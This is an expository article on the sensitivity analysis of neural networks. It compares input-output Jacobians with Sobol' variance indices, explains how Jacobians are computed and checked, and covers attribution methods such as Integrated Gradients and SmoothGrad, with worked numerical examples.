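# Input-output Jacobians and Sobol' indices in the sensitivity analysis of neural networks

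## Two questions about a network's sensitivity to its inputs

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a model's output depends on its inputs. Engineers, hydrologists and economists apply it to their simulations. It also applies to neural networks, which pass their inputs through layers of simple units joined by connections whose strengths, called weights, are learned from data. Two of its tools are the input-output Jacobian, a table of derivatives that describes a network's behaviour near one set of input values, and Sobol' indices, percentages that divide up the output's variation over many sets of input values. The two can rank the same inputs differently without either being wrong, because they answer different questions.

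Once training ends the weights stop changing, and the network is a fixed function $f$ from input numbers to output numbers. With a single layer of $K$ hidden units and one output, the function is

$$f(x) = c + \sum_{j=1}^{K} v_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x + d_j).$$

Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed activation function $\sigma$. The network's output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs. In *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, Horel and Giesecke (2019) fitted a network of this form, with 150 hidden units, to 76,247 property sales in Merced County, California, between 1970 and 2017. The network's 68 inputs include the last sale price, the area of the land, the month of sale and the tax bill, and its output is the logarithm of the sale price.

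A homeowner in Merced who is thinking of buying a strip of a neighbour's land might ask how a little more land would change the network's valuation of the house. This is the local question, and its answer can vary from house to house. A county official might ask which of the 68 inputs account for the differences among the network's valuations across the county. This global question may well have a different answer for San Francisco, even with the same network.

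Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, makes the same distinction. Local sensitivity is the derivative of the output at a chosen input, whereas global indices do not single out any input and serve as "a tool for studying the mathematical model". Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Position Paper*, add that the inputs are fixed numbers in a local analysis and random variables in a global one. They also point out that global sensitivity, unlike local, has no single agreed definition. Sobol' indices are therefore one of several ways to make the global question precise, and they take "variation" to mean variance. For engineering design, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, recommend global analysis for discarding unimportant parameters early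 on, and local analysis for finding out why a particular design has the stress or drag that the model predicts.

Local sensitivity can vary enough within one model to change which input matters most. *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* (2023) reports the partial derivatives of a network trained on a well-known set of California house prices from 1990. Longitude and latitude mattered most overall. Latitude had the lower average sensitivity of the two, but in some regions of the data the predicted price responded more strongly to latitude than to any other input. *High Dimensional Model Representation as a Glass Box in Supervised Machine Learning* (2018) analyzes variance on the same data, using an ensemble of decision trees instead of a network. It attributes about 26 percent of the variance to median income alone. Nearly half of that share came from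 income's correlation with other inputs, a complication that does not arise when inputs are independent.

### The terms, on a model with two inputs

A made-up house-price model is enough to put numbers on the vocabulary. Let $a$ be the size of a house in thousands of square feet above the first thousand, let $b$ be its nearness to the coast, from 0 inland to 1 at the shore, and let the predicted price in thousands of dollars be

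$$g(a,b) = 200 + 100a + 100b + 200ab.$$

A **partial derivative** is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The partial derivative with respect to size is $100 + 200b$, so an extra square foot adds 100 dollars to the price of an inland house and 300 dollars to that of a house at the shore.

The **Jacobian** is the matrix of partial derivatives at a given point, with a row for each output and a column for each input. In the house price example, it is the single row (100, 100) for the smallest inland house, at $a = b = 0$, and (300, 300) for a large house at the shore, at $a = b = 1$. If the model also predicted the rent, the Jacobian would have a second row. The Merced network has one output and 68 inputs, so its Jacobian has one row and 68 columns.

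Unlike everything so far, the global question depends on which houses exist, so answering it requires an **input distribution**, which gives the probability of each combination of inputs. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, and the four combinations are equally common. The predicted prices are then 200, 300, 300 and 600, with a mean of 350. The **variance** is the average squared distance from the mean, which is (22,500 + 2,500 + 2,500 + 62,500)/4 = 22,500. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 150, or 150,000 dollars.

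**Independence** means that the value of one input carries no information about the value of another. Size and location are independent in this example because half of these houses are large, half are at the shore, and a quarter (1/2 × 1/2) are both. If builders put large houses only at the shore, the inputs would be dependent.

A **conditional expectation** is the average output over the cases in which an input has a given value. Inland houses average 250 and shore houses 450. The variance of those two averages is 10,000, which is 44 percent of the total variance of 22,500, and in this sense location accounts for 44 percent of the variation in price. By symmetry, size accounts for another 44 percent. The remaining 11 percent comes from the term $200ab$, the premium for being both large and at the shore. It is an **interaction**, a part of the output's behaviour that no sum of separate effects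 can reproduce. Sobol' indices are shares of the variance like these three.

If all the houses are inland and the model stays the same, location no longer varies, so it accounts for none of the variation in the output and size accounts for all of it. But the derivative with respect to $b$ at a small inland house is still 100, because the output would still change if the location did. A global index is defined by the input distribution as well as the model, so quoting it without the distribution leaves out part of its definition.

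Both kinds of answer describe the model, and only indirectly the housing market. The Merced network takes a tax amount as an input, and a higher value may well change the predicted price, but this does not mean that an owner who pays more tax will sell for a different sum. As Scholbeck and colleagues note, the predictive model alone is not enough to determine whether an input causes a change in the real outcome. That requires further assumptions, such as a diagram of what causes what.

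### A three-input function that is also a network

The function

$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3) = x_1 + x_2x_3$$

is about the smallest on which derivatives and variance shares give clearly different pictures. Its inputs are independent standard normal variables: each follows the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so that about 68 percent of draws fall between −1 and 1. At the input (1, 2, 3) the output is 1 + 2·3 = 7. The input $x_1$ acts on its own, while $x_2$ and $x_3$ act only through their product. The partial derivatives are 1, $x_3$ and $x_2$, and the output variance is 2, half of it due to $x_1$ and half to the interaction.

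A product may look like something that a network, built from weighted sums, cannot compute. It can, because

$$(x_2+x_3)^2 - (x_2-x_3)^2 = 4x_2x_3.$$

Three hidden units are enough. One passes $x_1$ through unchanged, and the other two square their weighted sums. All the added constants are zero.

| Hidden unit | Weighted sum of inputs | Activation | Value at (1, 2, 3) | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
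| 1 | $x_1$ | identity | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | $x_2 + x_3$ | square | 25 | 1/4 |
| 3 | $x_2 - x_3$ | square | 1 | −1/4 |

The output is 1 + 25/4 − 1/4 = 7, the correct value. *Universal Approximation with Deep Narrow Networks* (2019) includes a lemma that the same pair of squaring units represents multiplication exactly.

Few practical networks have squaring units, but common activation functions can approximate them. One example is the SiLU, $s(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$, a smooth curve that is nearly flat for very negative $z$ and close to $z$ itself for large positive $z$. Adding its values at $z$ and $-z$ gives $z\tanh(z/2)$, which near zero is almost exactly $z^2/2$. To approximate $x^2$, one can therefore divide $x$ by a large number $\lambda$, feed the result to two SiLU units with opposite signs, and multiply the sum of their outputs by $2\lambda^2$. The error is roughly $x^4/(12\lambda^2)$, which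 can be made as small as one likes by increasing $\lambda$. Two squares take four units, and *Approximation with SiLU Networks* (2025) proves that a network with one hidden layer of four SiLU units can approximate a product to any chosen accuracy on any bounded range of inputs. The restriction to a bounded range matters little here, since fewer than one standard normal draw in a million falls outside ±5.

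Networks also learn such functions in training. In a simulation, Horel and Giesecke generated 100,000 examples from a formula that contains the term $X_2X_3$ alongside a square, a cosine, an exponential and a small linear term. Their network of 25 sigmoid units (the sigmoid is an S-shaped activation function) reached a mean squared error of 0.00031 on new data, close to the level of the noise they had added. A linear model, which cannot express a product, had an error of 0.35.

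### Sensitivity to inputs and sensitivity to weights

In the literature on neural networks, "sensitivity" can also refer to how much the output would change if a weight were slightly different. The three-unit network shows why this is separate from sensitivity to the inputs. Doubling the incoming weights of both squaring units and changing their output weights to 1/16 and −1/16 leaves the function unchanged, along with its Jacobian at every input and all its Sobol' indices. But the derivative of the output with respect to the second unit's output weight equals that unit's value, which at (1, 2, 3) rises from 25 to 100.

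Sensitivity to weights thus depends on how the function is built. Choi and Choi (1992) studied it in *Sensitivity analysis of multilayer perceptron with differentiable activation functions* because many sets of weights give approximately the same input-output mapping, and a designer who expects small implementation errors will want a set that tolerates them. *Sensitivity Analysis for Neural Networks*, the book by Yeung, Cloete and colleagues (2010), uses the term for both parameters and inputs, so a work's title does not reliably show which kind of sensitivity it covers. The non-uniqueness of weights is also a problem for methods that judge inputs by the weights, but not for scores computed from the function itself. Horel and Giesecke object that the importance score Garson proposed in 1991 depends on weights that the data do not uniquely determine.

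### Where the two methods come from

Researchers began using derivatives with respect to inputs to study neural networks in the early 1990s. Hashem (1992), in *Sensitivity analysis for feedforward artificial neural networks with differentiable activation functions*, gave expressions for first and second derivatives in multilayer networks and compared them with the true derivatives of the function the network was modelling. The comparison matters because a network can approximate a function's values well but its derivatives badly. Fu and Chen (1993), in *Sensitivity analysis for input vector in multilayer feedforward neural networks*, derived the full Jacobian and related it to how well a network generalises and how well it corrects errors in its input.

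Other researchers, including Engelbrecht, Cloete and Zurada (1995) in *Determining the Significance of Input Parameters using Sensitivity Analysis*, wanted to know which inputs they could drop. *NeuralSens* (2020), which lists much of this early work, describes the usual procedure as computing the partial derivatives at every example in the training data. Each derivative is a local measure, but computing them across the data begins to address the global question.

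Sobol' indices date from the same years but come from a different field. Sobol' (1990), in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, proved a theorem on splitting a function into parts that depend on one input, two inputs and so on, and proposed a way to estimate sensitivities by random sampling. The paper came out in Russian, and an English version followed in 1993. Scholbeck and colleagues trace the decomposition back to a 1948 paper by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, and *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) dates variance-based sensitivity analysis to the 1970s. Sobol' called the introduction of the indices "more or less evident". The breakthrough, in his view, was an algorithm that estimates them from the function's values, without its formula or derivatives.

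Machine-learning researchers long paid little attention to sensitivity analysis. Scholbeck and colleagues complain that these researchers redeveloped tools that sensitivity analysis already had, such as partial dependence, a curve that plots the average prediction against one input. They also argue more broadly that interpreting a machine-learning model is sensitivity analysis. They define sensitivity so widely that this claim is hard to dispute and perhaps not very informative, but their historical complaint is well documented.

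Work on explaining image classifiers brought the fields together. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* treats the regions of an image as inputs, perturbs them with random masks and estimates Sobol' indices from the resulting changes in the classifier's score. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents the method as global sensitivity analysis for explainable AI. The connection is still incomplete in engineering, where Palar and colleagues found in 2026 that research on explaining models had developed largely separately from research on surrogates, which are models that approximate simulations using much less computation.

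## How the Jacobian of a network is computed

A feed-forward network passes its inputs through one layer after another, so the chain rule gives its Jacobian as a product with factors from each layer. In matrix form, layer $l$ turns the previous layer's values $s_{l-1}$ into $s_l = \sigma(z_l)$, with weighted sums $z_l = W_l s_{l-1} + b_l$, where $W_l$ holds the weights and $b_l$ the added constants. When the previous layer's values change slightly, the weighted sums change at rates equal to the weights. Each unit's value then changes at a rate equal to the slope of the activation function at that unit's own weighted sum. No unit's value depends on another unit's sum, so the slopes fill the diagonal of a matrix $D_l$ that is zero everywhere else. If the network has $L$ layers and the last has no activation function, then

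$$J(x) = W_L\, D_{L-1}\, W_{L-1} \cdots D_1\, W_1.$$

Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz derive this formula in *NeuralSens* and provide software that evaluates it. They put inputs in rows and outputs in columns, so their matrices are the transposes of the ones used here and multiply in the opposite order. The weights are the same for every input, so the Jacobian varies from point to point only because the slopes do. The added constants do not appear in the product, but they affect the slopes by shifting the weighted sums.

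For the three-unit network that computes $x_1 + x_2x_3$, the product is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix}1 & \tfrac14 & -\tfrac14\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&2(x_2+x_3)&0\\0&0&2(x_2-x_3)\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&1\\0&1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The middle matrix holds the slopes, which are 1 for the identity unit and $2z$ for a unit that squares $z$. Multiplying the first two matrices gives $(1,\ (x_2+x_3)/2,\ -(x_2-x_3)/2)$. The second column of the last matrix adds the final two entries to give $x_3$, and the third column subtracts them to give $x_2$. The Jacobian is therefore $(1, x_3, x_2)$, which matches the result of differentiating the function directly.

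At (0, 0, 0) the Jacobian is (1, 0, 0), because both squaring units have zero slope there. At (0, 2, −1) it is (1, −1, 2). At this second point, raising $x_2$ by 0.01 lowers the output by 0.01, because $x_3$ is negative, and raising $x_3$ by 0.01 raises the output by 0.02.

The formula gives the network's exact derivatives, but these can differ from the derivatives of the function the network approximates. In one *NeuralSens* example, a network with ten hidden units learned $X_1^2 - 0.5X_2$ from noisy data that also contained an irrelevant input $X_3$. At the first data point, the network's derivative with respect to $X_2$ was −0.446 (the true value is −0.5), and its derivative with respect to $X_3$ was −0.044 (the true value is 0).

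### Forward mode and reverse mode

In practice, hardly anyone writes these matrices out. Libraries such as PyTorch and JAX use automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each elementary operation as the program runs and computes numbers instead of formulas. It can evaluate the matrix product starting from either end.

Forward mode starts at the inputs. To find the effect of $x_2$ at (0, 2, −1), it sets the rate of change of $x_2$ to 1 and those of the other inputs to 0. The three weighted sums then change at rates 0, 1 and 1. Multiplying these rates by the slopes 1, 2 and 6 gives 0, 2 and 6, which the output weights combine into 2/4 − 6/4 = −1. Each pass yields one column of the Jacobian, so this network needs three passes and the Merced network needs 68.

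Reverse mode first runs the network as usual, storing the weighted sums 0, 1 and 3, and then works backward from the output. The output weights 1, 1/4 and −1/4 are the output's sensitivities to the three hidden units. Multiplying them by the slopes gives 1, 1/2 and −3/2, and carrying these back through the first layer's weights gives (1, −1, 2). One backward pass yields a whole row of the Jacobian, however many inputs there are. Backpropagation, the standard way to train networks, is the same procedure applied to the weights. Blondel and Roulet (2024) note in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* that it also produces the derivatives with respect to the inputs, which training typically does not use.

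For a function with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs, computing the full Jacobian takes about $nc$ times as much computation as evaluating the function in forward mode, and $mc$ times as much in reverse mode. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, give $c$ as typically 2 to 3 and always below 6. They timed the derivatives of a formula from physical chemistry with 50 inputs and one output. Reverse mode took about 2 times as long as evaluating the formula, forward mode about 8 times and finite differences about 29 times. Forward mode and finite differences were faster than their number of passes would suggest, but the three methods ranked as expected.

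Reverse mode uses more memory than forward mode because it has to keep the intermediate values of every layer until the backward pass reaches them. Forward mode can discard each layer's values once it has computed the next layer's. Blondel and Roulet recommend reverse mode when there are fewer outputs than inputs and forward mode otherwise. An image classifier with 1,000 classes and 150,000 pixel values would need 1,000 backward passes for its full Jacobian, but only one for the gradient of a single class's score.

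Coding the layer-by-layer formula directly can still be faster for small networks. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques Based on Partial Derivatives* (Pizarroso Gonzalo, 2023) compared it with PyTorch's automatic differentiation on networks with 10 to 50 hidden units and found the formula faster. The slowdown of automatic differentiation was most noticeable for second and third derivatives, which the Jacobian does not require.

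### Finite differences as a check

A cruder method needs only the network's outputs. It moves one input a small step $h$ each way and divides the change in the output by the distance between the two points:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ is 1 for input $i$ and 0 for the others. This is the central difference; a one-sided difference compares $f(x+he_i)$ with $f(x)$ instead. In the running example any step works, because the function is linear in each input separately. Moving $x_2$ from 1.9 to 2.1 at (0, 2, −1) takes the output from −1.9 to −2.1, a slope of −1.

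When a function is curved, the error of a finite difference depends on the step size. The softplus activation $\ln(1+e^z)$ has a slope of 0.7311 at $z = 1$. With a step of 0.01, the one-sided difference is off by about 0.001 and the central difference by only about 0.0000015. Smaller steps reduce this error, but they also make the two outputs so close that subtracting them loses most of their accurate digits. Single-precision numbers, the default in deep learning, have about seven decimal digits. With a step of $10^{-6}$, the two softplus values in the central difference are only about twelve representable numbers apart, and rounding alone can change the estimated slope by several percent. Double precision, with about sixteen digits, reduces that error to around one part in ten billion.

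For this reason, PyTorch's function for checking automatic derivatives against finite differences has a default step of $10^{-6}$ that suits only double precision. According to a note in an older version of the PyTorch code, the check will probably fail on less precise inputs. In *Why is nn.Linear failing gradcheck?*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, one respondent recommends a step of $10^{-3}$ or $10^{-4}$ for single precision and calls such tests unreliable; the person who asked could pass the check only with $10^{-2}$.

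Central differences take two runs of the network per input, or 136 for the Merced network, so Blondel and Roulet reserve finite differences for tests and for functions that have few inputs and inaccessible code. A test can move all the inputs together in a random direction, which takes only two runs, and the resulting slope should equal the Jacobian multiplied by that direction. At (0, 2, −1), for example, moving every input at the same rate should change the output at a rate of 1 − 1 + 2 = 2, and a central difference gives exactly 2.

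### Which output to differentiate

A classifier usually ends with the softmax function, $p_c = e^{z_c}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which converts each class's raw score $z_c$, called its logit, into a probability $p_c$. An analyst can differentiate the logit, the probability, its logarithm or the log-odds $\ln(p_c/(1-p_c))$, and the results can differ greatly. Suppose there are two classes. Input A raises the first class's logit at a rate of 3 and the second's at a rate of 1, while input B raises both at a rate of 5. The derivatives for the first class are as follows.

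| Output | Input A, when $p = 0.5$ | Input A, when $p = 0.99$ | Input B, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.0198 | 0 |
| Log-probability | 1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Log-odds | 2 | 2 | 0 |

B affects the logit more than A does but has no effect on the prediction, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, point out that two training runs could therefore produce networks with identical probabilities but very different logit derivatives. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) goes further and concludes that the derivatives of an individual logit are meaningless on their own.

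The case for differentiating logits is that the derivatives of probabilities shrink towards zero as the classifier becomes certain. *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifying examples when some types of data are missing, differentiates the logit for this reason. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) provides some experimental support, finding that gradient methods localised the relevant parts of images better with logits than with probabilities. It also criticises work on attribution (scoring how much each input feature contributed to a prediction) for often failing to distinguish between the two.

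Whether the shrinkage is a fault depends on the question. At $p = 0.99$ the probability responds very little, and a small derivative is the correct answer for someone who asks about the probability. The shrinkage also does not change how the inputs rank at a given point, because the derivatives of the probability, the log-probability and the log-odds differ there only by a common factor. This fits some preliminary tests by Lerma and Lucas, in which probabilities and log-probabilities mostly gave indistinguishable results. In their illustration, the difference became visible with a method that combines derivatives from a series of inputs. In any such combination, the factor determines how much weight confident predictions get.

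Log-odds avoid both problems in the table. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) argues for using them to trace a language model's output to its training data. That work concerns derivatives with respect to weights, but the algebra of the final layer is the same for inputs. Log-odds seem a sensible default for explaining a class unless the probability itself is the quantity of interest.

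The predicted label is the one output to avoid differentiating, because it is constant within each class and jumps at the boundaries between classes. Its derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the boundaries. If the running example returned only whether its output was positive, its Jacobian at (0, 2, −1) would be (0, 0, 0).

### Training mode, kinks and discrete inputs

Networks with dropout or batch normalisation compute a different function during training than in use. Dropout randomly switches off units during training and scales up the rest to compensate. If it removed the third hidden unit of the running example and doubled the other two, the Jacobian at (0, 2, −1) would be (2, 1, 1) instead of (1, −1, 2), with the wrong sign for $x_2$. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's values by their mean and spread in the current training batch, so the prediction for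 one house depends on which other houses are in the batch. In evaluation mode, dropout is off and batch normalisation uses stored averages, so the Jacobian describes the function that people will use. Evaluation mode is also necessary for finite differences, because switching off different units in the two runs can change the output far more than a tiny step does. The code in *Mnist example gradient check*, another PyTorch forum thread, switches to evaluation mode before it computes differences.

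The ReLU activation function, $\max(0, z)$, causes a different difficulty. Its slope is 0 for negative $z$ and 1 for positive $z$, but it has a kink at zero and no derivative there. Most libraries set the derivative to 0 at that point, which can give a slope that matches neither side. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (2024) gives the example of $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \tfrac13\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which has slope 1/3 to the left of zero and 2 to the right. Automatic differentiation returns 0 at zero, while a central difference gives the average of the two slopes, 7/6. A failed check near a kink therefore does not necessarily mean that the code has a bug.

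In exact arithmetic a random input almost never lands on a kink, but rounding makes exact zeros more common. In *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a network that classifies handwritten digits. Setting the slope at zero to 1 instead of 0 changed the derivatives somewhere in the dataset for all of the networks in 16-bit precision, 40 percent in 32-bit and none in 64-bit. These were derivatives with respect to weights, and even in the affected networks they changed for only a few batches of data. But the Jacobian contains the same slopes, so recomputing a suspicious result in double precision is an easy precaution.

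A derivative describes the effect of a small change, but a discrete input may not be able to change by a small amount. A 0-or-1 input, such as whether a house has a garage, can only switch, so its effect can be measured as the difference between the network's outputs at 0 and 1. Language models receive words or parts of words, called tokens, as index numbers, and nothing lies between token 41 and token 42. The network uses each index to look up a list of numbers, the token's embedding, and its output can be differentiated with respect to those numbers. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists several ways to reduce the resulting derivatives to one score per token, including their mean, their length as a vector and their product with the embedding. If the derivatives for a two-number embedding are 3 and −3, the mean is 0 but the length is about 4.2, so the same token can look irrelevant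 or important depending on the method.

### Units and standardisation

A derivative has the units of the output divided by those of the input. For the smallest inland house, the house-price model's Jacobian is (100, 100) if size is measured in thousands of square feet, but (0.1, 100) if it is measured in square feet. Size then looks a thousand times less important than location, although the model's predictions haven't changed.

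Standardising an input, which means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation $s_i$, removes this dependence on its unit. One unit of the new input is one standard deviation of the old, so by the chain rule this multiplies the derivative by $s_i$. When half the houses are large and half are at the shore, the standard deviation of size is 0.5 thousand square feet, or 500 square feet, and the standardised derivative is 100 × 0.5 = 0.1 × 500 = 50 in either unit. The standardised derivative for location is also 50.

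Standardising a derivative makes it depend on which houses exist, because the standard deviation does. If only one house in 25 were at the shore, the standard deviation of location would be 0.196 and its standardised derivative 19.6, with the model and the house unchanged. A standardised derivative is therefore not purely local. It extrapolates from the slope at one point to the effect of a typical-sized change in the input, and the input distribution determines what size is typical. The raw derivative better suits the homeowner in Merced, who wants to know the value of an extra square foot. For comparing inputs in different units, however, Pizarroso Gonzalo warns that unnormalised inputs can give misleading results.

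Users often rescale inputs before passing them to a network, and automatic differentiation then returns derivatives in the rescaled units. The example supplied with the Python version of *NeuralSens* predicts Madrid's daily electricity demand after dividing temperature by 10 and demand by 100. A derivative of 0.5 from that network would mean that predicted demand rises by 5 gigawatt-hours per degree. The Merced network predicts the logarithm of the price, so a derivative of 0.01 means the predicted price rises by about 1 percent for each unit of the input.

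## What the Jacobian at one input explains, and where it misleads

A row of the Jacobian gives a linear estimate of how one output responds to changes in the inputs. If $J(x)$ is the row for the output $f$, and $d$ lists the change in each input, the estimate is the first-order Taylor approximation

$$f(x+d) \approx f(x) + J(x)\,d = f(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,d_i.$$

Each derivative's sign gives the direction of the response, and its size gives the rate. For a smooth network, the error of the linear estimate is at most $\tfrac12 M\lVert d\rVert^2$, where $\lVert d\rVert$ is the length of the input change $d$ and $M$, which comes from the second derivatives, is the fastest rate at which the slope changes between $x$ and $x+d$. For a fixed $M$, doubling the input change doubles the linear estimate but quadruples this bound.

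In the running example, $f = x_1 + x_2x_3$, the error is exactly $d_2d_3$. The Jacobian at (0, 2, −1) is (1, −1, 2), so raising every input by 0.1 should raise the output by 0.2, but the true rise is 0.21. Raising every input by 1 should raise the output by 2, but the true rise is 3.

ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so the Jacobian's estimate is exact until the change in the input crosses a kink between linear pieces. Beyond that, the estimate can be badly wrong, and the second derivatives at $x$ can't be used to predict the error because they are all zero.

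At the origin, the running example's Jacobian is (1, 0, 0). Both zeros are correct, because changing $x_2$ alone does nothing while $x_3$ is zero, and vice versa. But raising both by 2 changes the output by 4, while the linear estimate of the change is 0. An analyst who took the zeros to mean that $x_2$ and $x_3$ are irrelevant would discard two inputs that together account for half of the output's variance. The mixed second derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial x_2\partial x_3$, which is 1, would reveal the interaction. The Merced house-price network has 68 inputs, and therefore 2,278 pairs of inputs to check.

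### What would change the output, and what contributed to it

A derivative can also be zero because the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays there. At $x=2$ the derivative is 0, even though changing $x$ from 2 to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. They consider this a defect because, in their view, if an input differs from a reference input, called the baseline, in only one feature, and the two outputs differ, that feature must receive a nonzero attribution.

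The derivative is still correct, since a small change at $x=2$ leaves the output at 1. The requirement concerns a different quantity, how much $x$ contributed to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a linear model of an investor's capital after ten years, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sums put into two investments. The derivatives show that the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second for only 10,000.

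Ancona and colleagues call the derivative a local attribution and the product of derivative and input a global one. A global attribution in this sense still explains a single prediction and involves no input distribution. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) adopts the same distinction and recommends comparing methods only within each group, because the two groups capture different things.

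### Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad

The simplest measure of contribution is gradient times input, $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. For a linear model with no added constant, these products sum to the output. For the running example at (1, 2, 3) they are 1, 6 and 6, which sum to 13 although the output is 7, because $x_2$ and $x_3$ each get full credit for their product. The method doesn't fix saturation either, since an input of 2 times a derivative of 0 is still 0. Interpreting the products as contributions assumes that the function is linear from zero to the input, and that a value of zero means the feature is absent. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out that if black pixels have the value 0, the resulting map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball.

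Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients, which averages the derivative along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

The saturating function has slope 1 from 0 to 1 and slope 0 from 1 to 2. Its average slope is 1/2, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. In general, the attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. For the running example at (1, 2, 3) with a baseline of zeros, the derivative for $x_2$ grows from 0 to 3 along the line, so its average is 1.5, and multiplying by the change of 2 in $x_2$ gives an attribution of 3. The input $x_3$ also gets 3 and $x_1$ gets 1, for a total of 7.

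The result depends on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is near zero, such as a black image, but many inputs may meet that condition. In the running example, the point (0, 2, 0) also has an output of 0. Using it as the baseline assigns all 6 to $x_3$ and nothing to $x_2$, because $x_2$ has the same value at the input and the baseline. Each result is correct for its own baseline, so an attribution is incomplete without its baseline, much as a Sobol' index is incomplete without its input distribution.

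The attributions also depend on the path from the baseline to the input. Starting from zeros but raising $x_2$ first and then $x_3$ would also give $x_3$ all the credit for the product. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims have since appeared, and they prove uniqueness from four other sets of axioms. Only readers who accept the axioms will find such proofs persuasive. For the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, at (1, 3) with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients credits $x_1$ with the whole output, whereas a method from the economics of cost sharing gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between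 these answers somewhat subjective.

SmoothGrad addresses another problem. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image a tiny distance in a random direction. The result looked identical and the network still classified it correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated strongly along the way. They therefore average the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

$$\hat M(x) = \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla f(x+\varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

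*SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* reports that noise of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values worked well and that averaging over more than 50 noisy copies brought little visible improvement. As the number of copies grows, the average gradient approaches the gradient of a blurred version of $f$, whose value at each point is the average of $f$ over the noise around that point. SmoothGrad thus still measures local sensitivity, but of a smoother function, and the user sets the smoothness by choosing the noise level. For the saturating function at $x=2$, the average gradient is 0.02 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and 0.16 when it has a standard deviation of 1. At the origin of the running example, the average gradients for $x_2$ and $x_3$ are still 0, because positive and negative noise cancel out.

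| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum (output is 7) | Saturating function at $x=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 6 | 6 | 13 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 2, 0) | 1 | 0 | 6 | 7 | – |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 0.5$, many copies | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.02 |

Smilkov and colleagues conjecture that the fine fluctuations are meaningless, and the case for SmoothGrad depends on this assumption. They judged SmoothGrad's maps by eye because there is no correct map to compare them with.

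### Tests with random weights and random labels

Judging maps by eye can be very misleading. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network trained to classify photographs, with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output back to the input, and compared the new map with the original at each stage. They also trained small networks on pictures of digits and clothing with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 percent of the labels, then compared their maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

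The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the backward pass, produced the same maps for the photographs no matter how many layers were random. Its maps are often the sharpest, but they resemble the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network at all.

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depends on whether the comparison includes the signs of the attributions. The rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized when signs were included, but when they were ignored it remained high, and the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible after several stages. Multiplication by the input explains this. In a linear model with random weights, each attribution is a pixel's value times a random number, so the map is a noisy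 copy of the photograph, and a bird visible in the map may simply come from the photograph.

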